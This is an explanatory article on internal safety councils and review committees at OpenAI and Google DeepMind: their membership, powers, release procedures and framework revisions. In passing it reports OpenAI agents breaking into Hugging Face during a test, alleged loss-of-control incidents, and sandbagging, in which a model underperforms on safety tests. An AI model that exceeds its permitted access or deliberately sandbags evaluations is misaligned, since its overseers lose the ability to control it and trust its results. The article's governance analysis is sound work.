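# Internal safety councils and review committees at AI developers

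## What a safety council is and how it differs from a safety team

A safety council, or review committee, is a standing body inside a company that develops AI. Its members hold other posts in the company and meet to judge evidence about a model's risks before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it to the public. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and two councils at Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

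A safety council needs only members, an occasion to meet and a written remit that sets out what the members review and who receives their conclusions. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on how it will develop AI. A council may meet on a schedule or in response to events. OpenAI ties its group's work to the reports that arrive before a model launch, and its published rules set no meeting schedule.

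### Committees and teams

The people who test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards against misuse usually belong to a safety team rather than a safety council. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) distinguishes teams from committees partly by working time. It defines a team as a permanent group of employees with a specific area of responsibility, whereas committee members usually look after theirs "in addition to their main activity". This difference in working time applies to the standing councils at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the paper also describes committees as temporary, which those councils are not.

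Who can produce evidence depends largely on who has the working time. Specialists write OpenAI's tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the tests cover five stages of the process, from the first idea to release. That is too much work for committee members to do between meetings. OpenAI described both a safety team and a safety council in the policy that set up its Safety Advisory Group. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the policy to 18 December 2023 in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI gave a Preparedness team the "on-the-ground work" of research, evaluation, monitoring and forecasting. The team was to send regular reports to the new group, a "cross-functional advisory body" with members from different departments.

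The committee judges the evidence, but its work overlaps with the safety team's. The Preparedness team's reports were to contain recommendations as well as findings, so the team would have formed a view before the committee met. Some committee members also come from the safety side of the company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page names Helen King, vice president for responsibility, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. Such a committee can add a second review by people who did not run the tests and who may also be responsible for other parts of the business.

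A safety team reports through a manager. For example, OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its risk policy (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). A safety council has no such manager. Its members still report to the bosses in their main jobs, and the council as a whole passes its conclusions to senior management. This can put members in an awkward position, because arguing against a release may mean arguing against their own boss. Schuett and colleagues list weak protection from repercussions among the drawbacks of any internal board.

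Closing a team also has different effects from closing a committee. A company that closes a team has to dismiss its staff or find them other work, and it may lose their tests and shared knowledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided the work, by subject, among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A company can also keep a team intact but move it within the hierarchy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google is moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organization.

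When a safety committee ends, its members keep their jobs, but they no longer have to bring the evidence together, and executives no longer receive a recommendation they must accept or reject. This loss is probably harder for outsiders to see than the end of a safety team, because a committee can stop meeting without any change to the organization chart.

The companies do not use the words "team" and "committee" consistently. In its 2025 announcement of a revised policy, OpenAI called the Safety Advisory Group a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". By the tests above it is a committee, because its members review reports that others have written and make recommendations to the company's leadership.

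### Staff, directors and outsiders

Safety teams, safety councils and board safety committees have similar names, so readers of company documents easily confuse them. The councils described so far consist of staff. Above them are committees of the board of directors, which oversees management and can replace the chief executive. In an account of its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) lists its safety teams, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as separate layers, and says it announced the board committee in May 2024. Directors, unlike staff, can overrule the chief executive. But they also tend to know less than staff, because many work part-time and rely on what management tells them, as Schuett and colleagues point out.

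Panels of outsiders make up the remaining level. A company can bind itself by contract to follow such a panel, which it can hardly do with a committee of its own employees. If it ignores the panel anyway, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Bodies with similar sizes and names can have very different powers. Microsoft's AETHER Committee had 20 members and Meta's Oversight Board had 22 when Schuett and colleagues compared them, but AETHER advises Microsoft's leadership, while the Oversight Board's rulings on Facebook and Instagram posts bind Meta. Outside panels can also be short-lived. Google shut down its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, following protests over its membership.

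Outside organizations may also do the work of a safety team. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine models and monitoring systems inside its laboratories. These organizations test and report, but they do not sit as a panel that rules on releases.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations to both management and the board on the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI.

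### The path of a release decision

Developers differ in the details, but a release decision that involves a committee runs roughly as follows.

A safety team starts by testing the model against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Critical covers abilities that open a new route to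 severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The team then writes up its results. OpenAI's team produces two documents, one on what the model can do and another on the safeguards around it. The write-up matters because tests alone rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold describes a real-world ability, such as a novice now being able to make a weapon, while an automated test measures a proxy for it, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory work. A low score may help rule the ability out, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian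 and European law, makes clear that a high score does not prove the model has it. In some cases OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that the model was below it.

The committee's members read the reports and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. They may ask for more evidence, such as trials by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, they assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Suppose a model knows enough to help a novice make a pathogen, but it refuses most such requests, and monitors catch most of the users who get round the refusals. The residual risk depends on how likely it is that someone gets past both safeguards, and on how much harm that person could then do. Neither is known precisely, so two careful readers of the same report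 can disagree.

An advisory committee sends its view to an executive, who may reject it. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A deciding committee must approve a release before it can go ahead. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum appears to be of this kind, since Google writes that it "approves model releases". If members are slow or divided, a release can go ahead without an advisory committee's view, but not without a deciding committee's approval. Senior managers or directors can dissolve either kind of internal committee.

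The board of directors is involved last, if at all. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee may review a decision and demand information, and the full board may reverse the chief executive's decision. Around the time of release, the developer publishes a system card, which Google calls a model card, reporting on the model's testing, risks and safeguards. The company's own staff write the card, and it is the only part of the process that most outside readers see.

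A company can also run through these steps at points other than public release. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own precautions.

The table lists the main bodies at the two companies. For the Google bodies, it gives the date of a document showing that they existed by then. Belias (2024), then head of product policy and partnerships at Google DeepMind, named the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council in slides from September 2024. The Responsibility and Safety Council is certainly older than the slides, since Google DeepMind calls it "longstanding".

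| Body | Founding date | Level | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | December 2023 | Staff | Advises; the chief executive or a designee decides |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Announced May 2024 | Board of directors | Reviews decisions; the full board may reverse them |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | By September 2024 | Staff | Evaluates projects and advises teams |
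| AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | By September 2024 | Staff | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) | By February 2026 | Internal; members not named | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council (Google) | By February 2026 | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises management and the board |

The OpenAI entries may soon be out of date. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, the policy that gives the Safety Advisory Group its role. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer.

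### What outsiders can see

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes minutes of these meetings. OpenAI promises to record the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but the company does not promise the public access to either. Google DeepMind names only the leaders of its two councils, and OpenAI's framework explains how the company appoints members but does not name them.

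AI developers wrote most of the documents that describe their own committees. A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised and who holds formal authority, but much weaker evidence of how often a committee disagreed with an executive or whether anyone listened when it did.

Sources from outside the companies each have their own weakness. Press reports depend on insiders, and companies contest them. The Next Web had to add OpenAI's denial to its article on the Preparedness team and admitted that it had not asked for comment before publishing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported that the suit alleged about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may make internal records public, but a complaint presents only one side's case. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI have closer access than any journalist. *OpenAI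 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces their terms. Apollo Research may publish unfavorable findings, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

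## The written rules of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has published two sets of rules for its Safety Advisory Group, the first in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and the second in version 2 of the framework in April 2025. Under both, the group makes recommendations, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The versions differ in how much information reaches the board and the staff, and in how much the group must rely on its own judgment rather than on a fixed scale.

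From the start, OpenAI intended the group to be advisory. Aleksander Madry, who then led the Preparedness team, wrote in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that OpenAI was creating an internal body to bring together expertise from across the company and "inform safety decisions".

### Members, chair and terms

Most powers over the group belong to "OpenAI Leadership", OpenAI's term for the chief executive or his designate. Leadership appoints the members and the chair. In the beta, OpenAI wrote that Leadership would consult the board on these appointments, "as is common for important roles in general". Version 2 has no such provision.

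Members serve for a year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI wants some members to stay on for their experience and others to bring a fresh view. Short terms also let leadership remove a troublesome member by not reappointing them, which attracts less notice than a dismissal. OpenAI does not discuss this effect, and outsiders cannot tell whether leadership has ever done this, because OpenAI names no members in either version. It also does not set the number of seats, reserve any for safety staff or exclude executives who run products.

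The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. Neither version of the rules contains a voting rule or a quorum. If most members think a model's safeguards are too weak and the chair disagrees, the chair can still recommend release to leadership under the published rules. The group has to explain its reasons, but OpenAI does not require it to disclose the disagreement.

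Both versions say, in almost the same words, that leadership can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a decision by refusing to end debate. This goes further than the power to reject advice. A rejected recommendation remains on file, so a director or an employee can compare it with what the company did, but there may be no recommendation on file if the chief executive decides before the group has finished its work.

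### What changed between the versions

| Matter | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Leadership chooses, in consultation with the board | Leadership chooses |
| Reports to the group | The Preparedness team reports monthly, also to leadership and the board | Staff submit a report on each covered model |
| Papers for the board | The board receives documentation without having to ask | The board's safety committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
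| Access for employees | Staff can see reports and decisions, with redactions | Staff can request a summary |
| Condition for release | Risk after mitigations is "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results, at intervals the group sets | Outsiders test some models, where OpenAI sees a need and testers are available |
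| Emergency practice | The group calls a safety drill at least once a year | OpenAI gives drills lower priority |

Several of these changes reduce what people other than the group and top executives learn automatically. Directors who have to request reports must already suspect that something is worth asking about, so they may miss problems they would have noticed if they received every report. The same is true of employees, who could once expect to see the reports themselves, apart from redactions, and now have to ask for a summary.

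The new condition for release changed the group's work. In the beta, OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before mitigations and once after. It could release a model only if every rating after mitigations was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if none was above high. To get the second rating, staff ran the dangerous-capability tests again on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in version 2. A model that refuses every test question will score low, even if a patient attacker could get around the refusals. Under version 2, staff assess each safeguard separately, and the group judges whether together they are enough.

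That is probably a better way to think about risk, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Anyone could compare a published rating of "high" with a rule that allowed only "medium", but the meaning of "sufficiently minimize" in a given case depends on what the group and then the chief executive consider sufficient. However, staff and committee members also needed judgment to arrive at the old ratings.

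OpenAI put less weight on drills because it was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. The drills were meant to rehearse the organization's response to a fast-moving emergency, including under "the pressures of our business or our culture". Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but it doesn't give the committee and executives practice in deciding what to do about it.

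### From threat model to release

Under version 2, OpenAI chooses which areas of ability to track before it has a model to test. It tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a system's capacity to speed up AI research. Each area must offer a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with 2021 tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which the beta covered, did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI now handles it under other policies.

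For each area, staff write a threat model that describes the specific ways the capability could lead to severe harm, and they set capability thresholds to match. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves these threat models. Its approval affects every later review, because staff design their tests around the routes to harm in the threat model and are unlikely to test for one it omits. The group also receives reviews of five other areas that OpenAI studies but does not yet track, including sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. The group judges whether the findings call for changing company practice or the framework.

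OpenAI then has to decide whether a particular model falls under the framework. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public. It also covers any agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only employees use it. OpenAI can review an existing model again if it changes the terms of the model's release, for instance by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A smaller model that staff derive from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

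In unclear cases, the group makes "the final determination" on whether the framework applies. This gives an otherwise advisory committee an important decision, since a model outside the framework never reaches the later stages. It is uncertain how binding that decision is, because OpenAI's rule letting leadership decide without the group makes no exception for it.

#### The Capabilities Report

Once a model is covered, staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests. They use the strongest settings and the best available tools to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Each test has a score, set in advance, which indicates that the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the group interprets them.

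The group then has three options. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend that staff implement and assess the matching safeguards. If the scores stayed below their marks, it can conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may include any investigation the group requests.

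The group does not have to follow high scores and also considers other evidence, such as how well the tests were designed. It should not be too reassured by low scores, because OpenAI treats every such result as a lower bound. Someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. This is a reason for caution when a score falls just short of a threshold, although version 2 sets no fixed margin for such cases.

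#### The Safeguards Report

For a model that needs safeguards, staff prepare a second document, the Safeguards Report. They can start work on the safeguards before the group has made its finding. The report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, with the safeguards meant to prevent each one. It also gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and an estimate of the residual risk.

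The report treats harm by malicious users separately from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. For malicious users, staff can argue that the model withstands attempts to bypass its refusals, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Staff can also combine these arguments. For example, a model whose refusals are too unreliable for a public release might still be acceptable for a small number of vetted customers.

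Here, too, the group has three choices. It can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more tests of them, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The listed recommendations do not include abandoning the model. In the beta, OpenAI described a pause as a last resort that might be necessary. In version 2, OpenAI drops that remark but still wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

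The group also considers what other developers have released. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

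#### Decision, reversal and record

Leadership decides on the group's recommendations and provides the money and staff for safeguards. Version 2 does not require leadership to wait for the board, so the board could reverse a decision when the public is already using the model.

The rules include a fast track for risks that develop too quickly for the usual sequence. The group deals with the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The beta gives a hypothetical example in which the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models and now expects a model in training to reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees, so the company stops training the model until it has mitigations that bring the risk down. In OpenAI's other example, about persuasion, leadership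 also accepts the group's view and the board sees no reason to intervene. Neither example covers a disagreement, when the rules would matter most.

Employees have a right to a summary that includes the group's recommendation, so they could find out if the company had released a model against that recommendation. They can also report suspected violations of the framework, which OpenAI promises to investigate. But overriding the group may not count as a violation. OpenAI commits not to release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it makes the group responsible for assessing whether they do. The text can be read to mean that a release against the group's finding breaks this commitment, or that the chief executive's power to accept residual risk includes the power to disagree with the group about what is sufficient.

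### The board committee above the group

When OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to oversee decisions that he or his designate had made. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and it continued under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

OpenAI's descriptions of the committee's power do not quite match. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with safety concerns. In version 2, two months later, OpenAI did not mention a power to delay releases and left reversals to the full board. A committee that can delay a release can act before the public has the model, without first persuading the other directors.

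In OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee stayed with the Foundation's board. Under the terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted, the committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a member of the corporation's board but may observe its meetings.

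The committee therefore has the formal power to stop a release that the chief executive has approved, but its members can use this power in time only if they know there is a reason to. Under the beta, the Safety Advisory Group's chair had to share each case with the board when forwarding it to leadership. Version 2 has no such requirement, so directors may depend on leadership to tell them when it has rejected the group's advice. Technical knowledge on the committee would help, because a member who understands the tests knows what to ask for. OpenAI added some in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at the company.

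### The rules in 2026

OpenAI changed several related rules in 2026 but kept version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document. The announcement describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers to the appendix of version 2 for details of how release decisions work.

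The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters than version 2. It applies to a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also brings back manipulation as a risk category, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

The Safety Advisory Group has a modest role in this scheme. Before a release, OpenAI writes a justification for accepting the model's risks, including the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI describes the justification as "informed by recommendations" from the group and from external experts, "as available and appropriate". That last phrase could apply to both the group and the experts, or only to the experts.

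The group reviews all changes to the Preparedness Framework but has less influence over changes to this document. It is one of seven parties that may propose an update, among them the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the head of preparedness. The legal department runs the update process. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union. Both receive the changes "for oversight", which does not require their approval. The Irish directors also oversee the risks themselves for the purposes of European law, so the group now has two boards above it.

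#### The planned rewrite

The revision of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August could affect the group more directly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dates from 2023 and that the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. The other measures it describes are technical, such as stronger monitoring and more computing power for research into how models reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also describes new monitoring, alignment and security measures, but no change to the powers of the group or the chief executive.

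In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level in September 2026 and the new version has apparently not yet appeared. If OpenAI follows its existing procedure for amendments, the group will review the draft and advise the chief executive on it, including on the limits of the group's own role, and leadership will decide.

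#### Safety documentation for training runs

OpenAI moved faster on training, publishing guidelines on 28 September for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about a system's risks that is backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI says that it cannot yet make its own as rigorous and that it is working on a framework for these practices.

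Two Chinese-language news reports, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describe who would review the documents. After the training team makes its case, another employee writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the training run.

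The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews are to reflect this. Internal overseers such as the Safety and Security Committee should also be able to read the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check them. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

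These provisions fill some of the gaps in the rules for the Safety Advisory Group. The dissent report ensures that an opposing view is included in the file, whereas the group's chair can leave one out. The veto makes the senior reviewers a deciding body because any one of them can stop a run. Neither report mentions a role for the Safety Advisory Group or explains whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

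The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In September, OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them. The Safety Advisory Group's procedure in version 2 still applies to the release of a finished model.

#### The November statement

Under version 2 of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the relevant reports for every deployment within the framework's scope. The wording of OpenAI's statement of 18 November raises some doubt about that. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users, but says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

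The word "may" could be harmless, because the statement also covers decisions about research in isolated computing environments, many of which probably never needed to go to the group. The word could also mean that a required step has become optional. A public statement does not amend the framework, so the stronger wording of version 2 should still apply to releases. The planned rewrite will be better evidence of what OpenAI intends.

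### Should the chief executive be able to overrule the group?

Critics have doubted this arrangement since the group was formed. CNN's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* (2023) cited critics who thought it was not enough to rely on companies to regulate themselves and wanted lawmakers to do more. The written rules give such critics substantial grounds for concern. The chief executive or his designate chooses the members, decides each year whether to keep them, appoints the chair, and may reject the group's advice or go ahead without it. He also answers for the company's commercial success, so he directly bears the consequences of a delayed release. Most of the people who would suffer if he accepted too much risk are outside the company and have no part in the decision.

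There is still a reasonable case for leaving the decision to one person. Members of a committee can each blame the others for a decision, while a chief executive who signs off on a risk cannot. The group also judges only the risk of severe harm in a few areas, and someone has to weigh that risk against other considerations, such as the benefit of giving a model with strong cyber abilities to people who defend networks. A veto might even weaken the group's advice, because leadership would have more reason to appoint agreeable members, and members might soften a finding that would stop a launch by itself.

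One safety argument for the rule against filibusters is that the chief executive could halt a release at once if a dangerous ability is discovered overnight, without waiting for the group to meet. But this argument only supports letting leadership stop a release alone. OpenAI could allow that and still require the group's recommendation before a release goes ahead, but neither version makes that distinction.

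The accountability argument also depends on someone finding out about an override. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major release decisions, subject to redactions, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. The chief executive is therefore much less accountable to the public than to people inside the organization who think to ask.

OpenAI's guidelines for training weaken the claim that a veto is unworkable. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that those guidelines would be enough but thought they would be far better than current practice if the company carried them out in full. A veto may be easier to accept during training, when no customer is waiting for the product, than just before a launch. OpenAI could also make overrides easier to detect without giving the group a veto, by requiring a written recommendation before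 every covered release and a written explanation to the Safety and Security Committee whenever the chief executive departs from it. The chief executive would still make the decision, but the directors would learn of the disagreement in time to act on it.

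## The written remits of Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind describes its two councils in a letter to the British government, a web page, blog posts, a job advertisement and one version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. These descriptions are largely consistent about what the councils look at, but not about whether they advise or approve. The newest version of the framework doesn't mention either council.

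### The Responsibility and Safety Council

Most of the public detail about the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) dates from October 2023, when the company answered a British minister's questions ahead of an international summit on AI safety. In its letter to the minister, Google DeepMind (2023) described the RSC as a "rotating set of Google DeepMind senior leaders", meant to represent different teams and functions. By then, the council had held regular review meetings for more than five years. It seems to have grown out of DeepMind's earlier institutional review committee, so the meetings probably began before the council had its current name.

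A review starts with a safety team, Responsible Development and Innovation, which checks whether a model that colleagues want to build or update could pose ethical or safety risks. If it could, the team and the developers write a standardized Ethics and Safety Assessment, which covers the model's risks and benefits, how they might come about and what the developers plan to do about the risks. They revise the assessment during development and sometimes consult outside experts, as they did around the release of the AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predicted protein structures.

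The RSC considers the assessment and the model's test results. It then recommends whether to continue developing or deploying the model, and can attach safety or ethical conditions. The developers work on safeguards in parallel with the council's sessions. Because an assessment can begin when someone proposes a model, the council may be able to object while the design is still easy to change. OpenAI's written procedure for a particular model starts later, with tests of an existing model.

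In the letter, Google DeepMind gave one example of the council's influence, writing that the RSC can prompt the invention of new safeguards such as SynthID, a tool that puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated content. This is limited evidence of the council's power because it concerns a safeguard the council encouraged, not a project it turned down.

Later descriptions are shorter and put more weight on cooperation. A March 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's website describes the RSC as "advising and partnering with research and product teams". *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that the council monitors emerging risk, reviews ethics and safety assessments and works across teams to "implement relevant technical and policy mitigations". None of these descriptions gives the RSC a veto. A council that helps build the safeguards will understand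 them better than one that only reads reports, but may find it harder to judge them impartially.

The choice of chairs matters more for an advisory body, whose influence depends on whether people listen. Co-chair Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, manages DeepMind's day-to-day operations, according to TIME's *Lila Ibrahim*. A research team would probably hesitate to ignore her recommendations. She also has to keep the organization on schedule, which gives her a reason to dislike delays. The other co-chair, Helen King, comes from the safety side. She was one of the leaders who oversaw the writing of the first Frontier Safety Framework, and the company has promoted her from senior director to vice president since April 2025.

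#### The standard the council applies

The AI Principles, against which the RSC judges projects, have become less specific since the council's 2023 description. Google introduced them in 2018 with seven objectives, among them that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias and undergo testing for safety. It also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
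- weapons
- surveillance that violates international norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In February 2025 Google revised the principles and dropped this list. A year later, in its *Progress Report*, Google summed up its commitments as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress.

The revision affects the council even though its job description has stayed much the same. A ban on weapons gives reviewers a fairly definite question to answer, and a team can't avoid it by citing a project's benefits. Principles that call for both boldness and responsibility require reviewers to weigh one against the other. The old list also left some room for judgment, because its first item allowed Google to proceed with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

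### Reviews elsewhere in Google

The AI Principles apply to the whole company, and after 2018 Google set up a separate process to put them into practice. In its 2023 letter, Google DeepMind described a central team that reviews the ethics of new AI and other advanced technologies before launch. The team works with internal specialists in fairness, security, privacy, human rights and the social sciences, and consults Google's employee resource groups for cultural context.

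Google set up a council of executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council, to handle cases too difficult or far-reaching for its reviewers to settle. By 2023 there was also a Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives, to assess "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. The two bodies have similar roles, so the newer one may have replaced the older or taken over part of its work.

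These reviews add to the RSC's. DeepMind builds models and other parts of Google build products on them, so a model can go through DeepMind's process once and then be reviewed again as part of each product. This division still held in 2026. According to the *Progress Report*, Google reviews its many application launches through its general launch systems, central expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of application. A model that is acceptable by itself may need another review when a product lets it read a user's email or make purchases.

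### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council (ASC). The council existed by May 2024, when Google DeepMind was advertising for an AGI Safety Manager whose core duties included managing "the operation of our AGI Safety Council." The manager would join the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which also prepares assessments for the RSC. Both councils therefore relied on the same team for part of their support, and both could miss a risk that the team overlooked.

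The ASC has a narrower subject than the RSC. It analyzes the risks of AGI and how best to handle them, and recommends safety measures. According to Google DeepMind's website, the council's purpose is to protect the company's processes, systems and research against extreme risks from powerful future systems.

The boundary between the ASC's work and the RSC's is less clear. Dragan and colleagues write that the ASC works closely with the RSC to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, which is the RSC's own task applied to one subject. A present-day model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would seem to fall to both councils, to the RSC because it is a current project and to the ASC because the harm is extreme. Google DeepMind publishes no rule for dividing such cases, or for what happens if the councils disagree.

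### Who approves a release under the Frontier Safety Framework

Before it had a framework, Google DeepMind said in the 2023 letter that it was exploring a scheme that would give a committee a different kind of control. Staff would put each frontier model in a risk category before training, based on its expected performance and with some margin for error. They would watch for unexpected jumps during training and afterwards apply the safeguards that the category called for. Anyone who wanted weaker safeguards would have to take the model to an expert committee, so the stricter safeguards would stay in place if the committee was slow or divided.

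#### Versions 1.0 to 3.0

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, gave no committee a role. The company aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. (Effective compute combines model size, dataset size, computing power and algorithmic improvements.) If a model reached the warning threshold in these tests, staff would write a response plan. If safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to keep the model within limits. The framework didn't assign anyone to approve the plan, and the company was still exploring when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies".

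Version 2.0 filled that gap in February 2025. When a model reached an alert threshold, set somewhat below a Critical Capability Level, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. Google DeepMind (2025) gave the ASC, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples. The ASC would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

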